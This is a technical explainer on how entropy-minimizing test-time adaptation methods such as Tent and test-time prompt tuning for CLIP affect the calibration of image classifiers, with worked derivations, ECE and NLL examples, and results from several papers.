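# Calibration and overconfidence after entropy-minimizing test-time adaptation

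## Test-time adaptation, entropy, confidence and calibration

Test-time adaptation methods in machine learning update a trained model, or how it makes predictions, using unlabeled data while the model is in use. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the usual approach is entropy minimization, which adjusts the model to make its predictions less uncertain. This often improves accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. However, the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, tends to rise by more than its accuracy, so a classifier may be 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Anyone who uses the 90% to decide whether to act on an answer or pass the case to a person is relying on an overestimate.

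### Distribution shift and adaptation without labels

A classifier's accuracy carries over to new data only as far as the data resemble its training examples. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, separated two cases. Under covariate shift, the images look different, through blur or noise for example, but each still belongs to a class the model knows. In the other case, the input belongs to none of those classes, so the model cannot answer correctly. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), then tested them on images with 16 types of distortion at five intensities. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and confidence matched accuracy less closely. Some overconfidence under shift therefore exists before adaptation, so a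 fair test of an adaptation method has to compare the adapted model with the unadapted one on the same images.

Retraining on labeled examples from the new conditions can correct for shift, but those labels are often unavailable. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) described a stricter setting, which they named fully test-time adaptation, where the method has only the trained model and the incoming unlabeled data. It cannot use the original training data, perhaps because that data is private or too large to process again.

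Methods differ in how long their changes last. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 adaptation methods, defines episodic adaptation as adapting to a single test sample using only the information in that sample. Online adaptation processes a sequence of batches and uses information from earlier ones. This gives an online method more to learn from, but a bad update can affect every later image.

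### From scores to probabilities

A classifier with $K$ classes first produces $K$ raw scores, or logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its confidence. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

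$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes get equal probability. It is computed only from the model's output, so a method can minimize it without labels.

Temperature is a positive number $T$ that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 softens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out, the class with the highest logit stays on top whatever the temperature, so accuracy does not move. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0:

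| Temperature | Probabilities | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 87% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 51% | 1.02 |

All three rows have the same predicted class. From the middle row to the top row, entropy falls and confidence rises, which is called sharpening. In other cases, sharpening can also change the predicted class.

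### Tent

Tent, short for test entropy, made entropy minimization a standard tool for test-time adaptation. Wang and colleagues observed that, on a dataset of artificially corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often and heavier corruption produced higher entropy. This suggested that reducing entropy might also reduce errors.

They did not let the method change the whole network. Many image classifiers contain normalization layers, which take each channel (one of the many feature maps inside the network), subtract its mean $\mu$, divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

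$$x' = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Tent discards the means and standard deviations from training and estimates new ones from each incoming batch of images. After making its predictions for the batch, it takes one gradient descent step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ to lower the entropy of those predictions. Because the step comes after the prediction, it first affects the next batch. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. In experiments, updating all the parameters instead never beat the unadapted model.

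Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Tent makes this harder by optimizing a batch of predictions together through shared parameters. However, nothing in its loss distinguishes a correct confident prediction from an incorrect one.

On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet images with 15 types of corruption at five severities, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a baseline that re-estimated the normalization statistics without gradient steps. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100, re-estimating the statistics cut the unadapted model's error from 67.2% to 42.6%, and Tent's entropy minimization cut it by about five more points, to 37.3%. But Tent raised the error of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% when adapting it to photographed house numbers.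 It also brought no improvement on CIFAR 10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets made by repeating the original data collection, which introduced a natural, unknown shift.

Later work has weakened the intuition that entropy minimization works mainly by reinforcing predictions that are already right. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took images with Gaussian noise, removed every one that the model initially classified correctly, and let Tent adapt on the rest. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 points when Tent had all the images, although removing the correctly classified images should have ruined adaptation if the intuition were right. Press and colleagues argue instead that the loss first pulls the model's internal representations of test images into tighter clusters close to those of the training images. After many more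 steps the clusters drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls. Entropy keeps dropping in both phases, so low entropy does not guarantee that the model has improved.

Wang and colleagues discuss confidence in only one remark, near the end of their paper, where they say that the entropy loss "may interact with calibration", since better uncertainty estimates could drive better adaptation. Most later work has instead studied how adaptation damages calibration, which happens because a step can lower entropy just by widening the gaps between logits.

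### CLIP and test-time prompt tuning

Much of that later literature uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training pushed the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart.

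To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short description of each class, typically "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and runs each through the text encoder. The resulting vectors are the text features. The image goes through the image encoder, and the score of class $k$ is the cosine similarity between the image vector $v$ and the text feature $t_k$, a measure of how closely the two point in the same direction. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

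$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(v, t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v, t_j)/\tau}}$$

The unadapted model's prediction is called zero-shot because CLIP has seen no labeled examples from the task. Changing the class descriptions gives a new classifier without retraining. Their wording affects accuracy, and Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% over the bare class name.

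The constant $\tau$ is a temperature that CLIP learned in training. Its value is 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies every similarity by 100. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 to three class descriptions. The logits are 27, 26 and 25. The softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the probabilities are the ones in the middle row of the table above, with a confidence of 67%. If the similarities spread to 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24, the confidence becomes 87%. Very small movements of the text features can therefore change CLIP's confidence a great deal.

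*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduces test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which deliberately changes the text features. For each test image, TPT adapts the prompt, the "a photo of a" part of the description, and keeps both encoders fixed. The text encoder receives those four words as four vectors, which gradient descent can adjust like any other parameters.

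1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image (random crops, in the original experiments on ImageNet and its variants) and add the image itself, for 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the starting prompt and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six of them, and discard the rest.
4. Average the class probabilities of the views that remain.
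5. Take one gradient step on the four prompt vectors to lower the entropy of that average.
6. Classify the original image with the tuned prompt, then go back to the starting prompt for the next image.

In symbols, with $S$ the set of selected views and $p_k(i)$ the probability that view $i$ gives to class $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k, \qquad \bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} p_k(i)$$

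The entropy of the average is different from the average of the entropies. If one view gives "cat" a probability of 100% and another gives "dog" 100%, each has an entropy of zero, but their average is an even split with an entropy of $\log 2$. The loss is therefore low only when the views are confident and also agree, and Shu and colleagues intended it mainly to produce consistent predictions. Step 3 is included because a random crop may have cut out the object. It also means that the update is based on the views on which the model was already most confident.

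With a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16), TPT raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.73% to 68.98%. The biggest gain was on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong, where accuracy rose from 47.87% to 54.77%. Average accuracy over ten more specialized datasets, such as flowers, car models and satellite images, rose from 63.58% to 65.10%, a modest gain given that TPT needs 64 views and a backward pass for every image. Sheng and colleagues compared TPT with six other episodic methods under identical conditions on ten such datasets, using CLIP's ResNet-50 version, and none of the six beat TPT's average. They also report that gains in accuracy frequently come with a loss of trustworthiness, which they define to include calibration.

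### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the everyday version: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

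A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower than its accuracy. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so checking calibration requires grouping predictions with similar confidence. The standard way to show the result is a reliability diagram, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

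Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Here are ten invented predictions in bins of width 0.2; the two lowest bins are empty.

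| Bin | Confidence of each prediction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.44 (wrong), 0.48 (right) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.64 (wrong), 0.68 (right), 0.72 (wrong), 0.76 (right) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85 (right), 0.89 (wrong), 0.93 (right), 0.97 (right) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.16 |

The bins hold 20%, 40% and 40% of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.152, or 15.2%. The model gets six of the ten predictions right and has an average confidence of 73.6%.

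Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes another route and scores the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability of the correct class $y_i$ for input $x_i$. A model that gives the true class 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that example, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6, so NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily. NLL is also the usual criterion for choosing a temperature. Guo and colleagues fit $T$ by minimizing the NLL on held-out labeled examples, which reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted class. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Confidence Gap* that an episodic method has no such labeled set, so they use the confidence of zero-shot CLIP as the target.

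### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) stress in *C-TPT*, their work on prompt tuning, that neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees the other. Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. When they trained a network of the newer kind, its test error fell from 29% to 27% over a period in which its test NLL got worse, so its probability estimates were deteriorating even as its classification improved.

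Calibration is also separate from informativeness, meaning how well the confidence distinguishes one case from another. A model that is right 65% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 65% has an ECE of zero, because all its predictions fall in one bin where accuracy equals confidence. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them. Suppose a second model, also right 65% of the time, gives 95% to half of its predictions and 35% to the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. Its ECE is also zero, but a person with time to check half of the answers could check the 35% half and end up with far fewer errors than with the first model.

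NLL distinguishes the two models. If each confidence is treated as a forecast that the answer is right, the constant model scores 0.647 and the one that varies scores 0.423 (lower is better). Ovadia and colleagues explain the difference in terms of proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to the true probabilities. NLL is a proper scoring rule, and so is the Brier score, the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. ECE is not, so trivial predictors can reach a perfect value. In the same forecasting setup, the Brier scores are 0.2275 for the constant model and 0.1375 for the other. The whole difference comes from the component that measures how far individual predictions depart from the average, and the calibration component is zero for both models.

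A remedy for overconfidence can lower the ECE by making a model's predictions more alike, and this can't be detected from the ECE alone.

### Other limits of ECE

ECE depends on the bins. The ten predictions above have an ECE of 17.2% with bins of width 0.1, 15.2% with bins of width 0.2, and 13.6% with a single bin. Wider bins give lower values here because opposite errors cancel within them. With bins of width 0.1, the model is slightly underconfident on its two most confident predictions, which are both right, but a bin of width 0.2 merges them with the overconfident pair just below. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also notes that binning can conceal opposite errors inside a bin, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal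 width. A difference of about a point between two methods could easily come from the binning, but a jump from 4% to 11% is much harder to explain that way.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists among the weaknesses of ECE that its value shrinks as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, has 50,000, so their ECE values are not strictly comparable. Comparing methods on one dataset is safer. Lane also points out that some bins may hold few predictions or none, which makes their gaps noisy, and that standard ECE uses only the top class and ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. It therefore doesn't tell a doctor how reliable the probability given to the second diagnosis is.

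ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so a gap of 0.1 counts the same whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Entropy minimization raises confidence, which worsens the calibration of a model that is already calibrated or overconfident but can lower the ECE of an underconfident one. Telling these cases apart requires a reliability diagram, or at least the average confidence alongside the accuracy.

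ECE also needs labels, because computing it requires knowing which predictions were right. An operator who adapts a model on unlabeled images cannot compute ECE on those images and would not notice if it tripled. Researchers measure the ECE of adapted models on labeled benchmarks, withholding the labels from the adaptation method and using them only for scoring.

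## Why lowering entropy raises confidence even when accuracy hardly changes

The entropy loss uses no label, so its value doesn't depend on whether a prediction is right. Suppose a classifier gives a photo a probability of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The entropy is 0.898 whatever the animal is. The negative log-likelihood, which does use the label, is 0.51 if the animal is a cat and 2.30 if it is a fox.

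In practice, entropy minimization sharpens wrong answers about as much as right ones. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that TPT reduced the entropy of CLIP's predictions by an average of 0.50 on images the model classified correctly and 0.44 on those it got wrong. After adaptation, CLIP's wrong answers on DTD, a texture dataset, had a mean confidence of 61%.

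A low loss is also a poor guide to which adapted model is better. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, five times on images with severe zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropies all fell between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%.

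### What one step does to a prediction

The effect of a descent step on a single prediction follows from the derivative of the entropy with respect to each logit. Raising logit $z_k$ raises the probability of class $k$ and lowers all the others in proportion to their size:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ gives

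$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k)(\log p_j + 1) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

The appendices of *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *STAG* (2024) go through this derivation. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so with a step size $\eta$, logit $z_k$ changes by $\eta\, p_k(\log p_k + H)$. It goes up only if $\log p_k$ is greater than $-H$, which means

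$$p_k > e^{-H}$$

For the cat photo, $e^{-0.898}$ is 0.407, so only the "cat" logit goes up. With a step size of 1:

| Class | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.600 | +0.232 | 0.677 |
| Dog | 0.300 | −0.092 | 0.245 |
| Fox | 0.100 | −0.140 | 0.078 |

Entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.807, and confidence rises by almost eight percentage points. If the photo shows a fox, the model is now more confident in a wrong answer.

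The top class's probability always exceeds the threshold, except in an exact tie. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_k$ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, and the top class has the smallest $-\log p_k$. That value cannot exceed the average, so confidence is at least $e^{-H}$, and very low entropy forces high confidence. If the DeYO figures are mean entropies in nats over the same predictions as the accuracies, average confidence was at least 78% in every run, while the best run had an accuracy of 45%.

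*Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) contains a proof that minimizing entropy raises the largest probability. The proof assumes that all the other probabilities fall, which isn't always true. For example, an entropy-minimizing step can change probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 to 0.474, 0.443 and 0.083, so the second-largest probability also rises slightly. The largest probability still rises in every case, because its logit always gets the largest increase.

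How strongly entropy minimization pushes a prediction toward certainty depends on how confident the model already is. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) shows that the gradient vanishes as the top probability approaches 1 and when all classes are equally likely. With three classes, where the other two share the remainder equally, a step of size 1 raises the top logit by 0.07 at a confidence of 40%, by 0.33 at 80% and by 0.09 at 98%. Ma and colleagues see the small gradient at high confidence as a weakness, because the most certain predictions, which they consider the most reliable, contribute little to learning. For calibration, it means that the push toward certainty weakens at high confidence but never reverses.

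The explanation above assumes that the method can change each image's logits freely and independently. Tent instead adjusts scales and shifts shared by every image in the batch, and TPT adjusts four prompt vectors that feed into every class description. The gradient gives the direction in which the method pushes each prediction, but a particular image can still end up less confident because the update also depends on other images.

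### Lower entropy with the same answers

Some of the ways to reduce the loss leave every answer as it was. Multiply all the logits of a prediction by a positive number $b$. This is the same operation as dividing them by a temperature of $1/b$, so the predicted class stays put. Let $Z(b) = \sum_j e^{b z_j}$ and let $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ be the average logit, weighted by the probabilities $p$ that the scaled logits produce. Then

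$$H = \log Z(b) - b\,\mathbb{E}_p[z]$$

The derivative of $\log Z(b)$ is $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ is the variance of the logits under $p$. Two terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{dH}{db} = -b\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

Unless all the logits are equal, the variance is positive, so increasing $b$ lowers entropy. In the cat example, doubling the logits raises confidence from 60% to 78% and cuts entropy from 0.898 to 0.594. Tripling them raises confidence to 89% and cuts entropy to 0.374, so the loss falls by more than half while accuracy does not change.

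*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) makes a similar point about ordinary training. The paper splits the logit vector into a length and a direction, shows that the length doesn't affect the predicted class, and traces overconfidence to training that keeps making the vectors longer. But training with labels also penalizes excessive confidence when the model makes mistakes. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to $b$ is $\mathbb{E}_p[z] - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class. For the cat photo, it is −0.387 if the animal is a cat, +0.306 if it is a dog and +1.405 if it is a fox, so larger logits reduce the loss when the predicted class is correct and increase it when it is wrong. The entropy loss has no such penalty for mistakes.

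Guo and colleagues prove that temperature scaling gives the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies one constraint, which is that the probability-weighted average logit, summed over the examples, must equal the summed logit of the true class. This constraint holds when the derivative above, summed over the examples, is zero, and the labels enter only through it. Entropy minimization drops the constraint and lowers the entropy instead of maximizing it.

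This kind of scaling is more limited in CLIP because cosine similarity ignores vector length. TPT can still produce the same result by moving the text features. In the earlier example, where CLIP's confidence rose from 67% to 87%, every gap between logits doubled, which has the same effect on the probabilities as $b = 2$.

In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tracked Tent on a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers) as it adapted to ImageNet images with altered brightness. Entropy fell almost to zero as the logits grew, but accuracy did not improve over the first 250 batches. Tent also pulled the logits of different images toward one dominant pattern, which can change predictions, so scaling was only part of what happened.

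Chen and colleagues' results also limit the scaling argument. In a real network, the method can only enlarge one image's logits by changing parameters that other images also use, and this interferes with their predictions. When they adapted models with the sole objective of increasing the logit norm, accuracy fell to zero on every model. The algebra proves that the loss can fall without any change in accuracy, but not that a method that keeps enlarging the logits will preserve accuracy.

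### When calibration gets worse

Rising confidence worsens calibration only if confidence rises by more than accuracy does. If both rose by the same amount, the model would be as well calibrated as before. Whether confidence rises more than accuracy depends on the data and can't be derived from the loss.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, adaptation raises the number of correct predictions from 600 to 630 and the model's mean confidence from 0.62 to 0.80.

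| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 630 |
| Right answers implied by the confidence | 620 | 800 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 2 points | 17 points |

The adapted model is better at classification, but anyone who relies on its confidence will expect 170 more correct answers than it gives. The ECE after adaptation is at least 17%, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy. The ECE before adaptation could be 2% or higher, depending on how errors are distributed over the bins.

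Accuracy can be expected to lag because it changes only on images where the predicted class changes, while confidence can rise on every image. On 1,000 images, a 3-point gain in accuracy needs as few as 30 changed predictions, but matching an 18-point rise in confidence would take a net gain of 180 correct answers. The gradient makes such changes less likely by pushing each prediction toward the class already ranked highest. Predictions change mostly because of the shared parameters, or in TPT because of views that disagree with the original image.

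The available reliability diagrams usually show this pattern. Yoon and colleagues plot one for CLIP ViT-B/16 on Stanford Cars with the starting prompt "an example of". TPT raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.3% and ECE from 2.49% to 6.26%, and the diagram shows that the added calibration error is overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) has two diagrams for Tent on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The calibration error there is also overconfidence, and it grows steadily as the stream continues.

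Lowering entropy can improve the calibration of a model that starts out underconfident. Suppose the model above had begun with a mean confidence of 0.52 and 600 right answers, and ended with 0.68 and 630. Confidence would have risen by 16 points and accuracy by only three, but confidence would have gone from eight points below accuracy to five points above it. Further sharpening would widen the gap again and eventually cancel the improvement.

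### Cases in which calibration improved

Yoon and colleagues' results contain several such cases. The table compares zero-shot CLIP with TPT on three datasets: Oxford Pets (breeds of cats and dogs), Stanford Cars and Caltech101 (everyday objects). In the rows labeled "Four prompts", they averaged the logits from four slightly different starting prompts. The other rows use "a photo of a".

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
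|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | Pets | 83.8%, 84.5% | 5.91%, 3.65% |
| RN50 | Cars | 55.7%, 58.0% | 4.70%, 3.76% |
| RN50, four prompts | Cars | 55.6%, 59.2% | 7.34%, 3.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | Caltech101 | 92.9%, 93.8% | 5.50%, 4.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | Pets | 88.0%, 87.1% | 4.37%, 5.77% |
| ViT-B/16 | Cars | 65.3%, 66.3% | 4.25%, 5.16% |

Underconfidence before adaptation is the obvious explanation for the first four rows, but it is an inference, because ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence and the diagram for Cars is for the other model. The accuracy figures provide a partial check. If RN50 had been overconfident in every bin on Pets, before and after adaptation, its ECE would equal mean confidence minus accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points and ECE fell by 2.26, so mean confidence would have had to fall by about 1.6 points. That is unlikely with a method that lowers entropy, so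 the model was probably underconfident on at least a good share of the images. Under the same assumption, mean confidence on Cars with four prompts would have had to fall by about 0.7 points. On Cars with a single prompt, it would have risen by about 1.4 points while accuracy rose by about 2.3, so the model may have been overconfident both before and after adaptation, with ECE falling because accuracy rose more than confidence.

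On both Pets and Cars, TPT improved calibration for one model and worsened it for the other, so its effect depends on more than the dataset. The starting prompt also matters. Yoon and colleagues also started TPT from prompts trained with CoCoOp, a method that learns a prompt from labeled images and adjusts it to each input. With those prompts and ViT-B/16, ECE fell on six of the eleven datasets and average ECE rose only from 4.20% to 4.35%. With "a photo of a", the average more than doubled. Choi and colleagues write that entropy minimization "inherently drives the model toward overconfident predictions". The gradient does push confidence up, but the claim is too strong if it means that calibration always gets worse.

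When Tent improves calibration, the improvement can come from re-estimating the normalization statistics rather than from minimizing entropy. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (Han, Yang and Kim, 2026) reports an ECE of 10.18% for an unadapted model on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, and 5.49% after Tent, which does both. Re-estimating the statistics alone gave 4.85%, so the gradient steps added 0.64 points, even though they lowered the classification error further. The order was the same on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a smaller ImageNet), where the new statistics alone gave the lowest ECE, Tent was slightly behind, and the unadapted model was worst. Comparing Tent only with the unadapted model would therefore make entropy minimization appear to improve calibration, when in these tests it made calibration slightly worse.

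### The prediction that TPT optimizes and the one it reports

TPT lowers the entropy of the average prediction over selected views of an image, but takes the predicted class and its confidence from the original image, which may not be among those views. Choi and colleagues found that, under standard TPT, the class favored by the altered views differed from the class predicted for the original image in 20.9% of cases.

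Suppose, as an invented example, that the averaged views give the probabilities from the cat example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the original image gives 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, so the model would answer "dog". If the tuned prompt changes the original image's logits by the amounts in the table of logit changes above, the image's probabilities become 0.43, 0.40 and 0.17. The answer switches to "cat", and the confidence drops from 45% to 43% even though the loss went down as intended. If the original image had favored "cat", the same change would have raised the model's confidence.

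The loss also falls when the views agree more. Greater agreement among six crops may be good evidence about the class, but it does not determine how confident the model should be about the full image. The loss has no term that compares the prediction for the crops with the prediction for the full image, so TPT's confidence is a side effect of tuning the prompt for the crops.

TPT applies its entropy loss to crops but reports confidence for the original image. This mismatch makes the reported confidence hard to control, but probably isn't why the confidence is too high. All the views share the same text features, so changes that sharpen the crops' predictions will tend to sharpen the original image's too. Applying the entropy loss to the original image would remove the mismatch, but the gradient would still push confidence up whether or not the answer was right. Choi and colleagues address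 both problems together, replacing TPT's loss with one that acts directly on the original image's prediction.

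## Measurements on image classifiers adapted to a stream of data

An online method never returns to the original model, so each new batch is classified by a model that all the earlier batches have changed. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* isolated the effect on confidence by running Tent only on images with Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Calibration error rose steadily and was about three times as high at the end of the stream as at the start. The images at the end were no harder than those at the beginning, so the updates must have caused the rise.

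The team also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the model fixed while the stream of images went through 15 types of corruption. ECE fluctuated widely. It was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but their reliability diagrams looked very different. Calibration on a changing stream therefore varies even without adaptation, so the constant-noise experiment is the cleaner test of Tent.

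In a further test, they ran Tent at all five severities of the 15 corruptions and computed ECE separately for right and wrong predictions. Both values rose with severity. For right predictions, accuracy is 100% in every bin, so ECE is 100% minus the mean confidence. For wrong predictions, accuracy is zero, so ECE is the mean confidence. Heavier corruption therefore made Tent less confident in its right predictions and more confident in its wrong ones. The test did not compare adapted with unadapted models, so it does not show how much of this is due to adaptation.

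The absolute ECE values in this work are hard to compare with those of other studies because the team computes ECE for each batch and then averages the results. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 64 images, its accuracy on them will typically miss 80% by about four points by chance. This inflates ECE at both the start and the end of the stream, so it can't explain a threefold rise.

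### Why overconfidence accumulates

A simplified model shows why carrying updates forward matters. Suppose every image in a stream gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for its three most likely classes, and that these classes are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated. Let adaptation change only one number, the factor $b$ that multiplies all the logits of all images. The derivative in the previous section, $dH/db = -b\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$, gives the size of each update. With a step size of 1, the first five updates have these effects:

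| Updates so far | Factor $b$ | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.32 | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 73% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.93 | 77% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 81% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.45 | 84% | 60% |

An episodic method that takes one step per image would stay at 67%, because it resets $b$ to 1 before the next image. An online method takes its next step from the sharpened model and has no signal that this model is too confident. The gains shrink as confidence rises, but no update reverses an earlier one. Training with labels would leave $b$ at 1, because the derivative of the negative log-likelihood averages to zero when the probabilities match the class frequencies.

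In real networks, updates also change which class the model predicts and can raise accuracy. But *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) argues that severely corrupted images deserve low confidence however well the model adapts, because they have lost information that no update can restore. According to the paper, entropy-based methods such as Tent still push the model toward giving one class all the probability.

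### Tent compared with the unadapted model

The comparison is quite different when the baseline is the unadapted model. *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of Tent on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-34, a conventional image classifier, averaged over three runs. The paper is about a method that gives less weight to predictions that change when the last layer is slightly perturbed.

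| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.40% | 37.42% | 19.03% | 5.49 |
| Tent | 34.21% | 40.53% | 6.42% | 3.46 |
| Tent with the entropy loss doubled | 36.60% | 43.88% | 7.34% | 3.29 |

Tent cut ECE by two thirds. The unadapted model was very overconfident, and Tent raised accuracy by about 16 points but mean confidence by only three. In all three rows, ECE almost equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence.

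Tent also re-estimates the normalization statistics, so the first two rows do not isolate the effect of minimizing entropy. The last two rows isolate it better because they differ only in the strength of the entropy loss. Doubling that strength raised accuracy by 2.4 points and confidence by 3.4 points, so the model became slightly more overconfident. Han and colleagues' comparison in the previous section is consistent with this result.

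These results are compatible with the threefold rise on CIFAR-10-C. That rise was measured from the beginning of the stream to its end, while these results compare the whole adapted stream with an unadapted model. An online method can start with a large improvement in calibration, lose part of it as it runs, and still end up better calibrated than the unadapted model.

Adapted models can also be underconfident. Kim and colleagues tracked Tent on images with severe artificial fog. ResNet-34 stayed overconfident throughout the stream, while EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, stayed underconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy did not close for either network as adaptation continued. Sharpening the predictions further would help only EfficientNet-B0, but Tent has no labels, so it cannot detect whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

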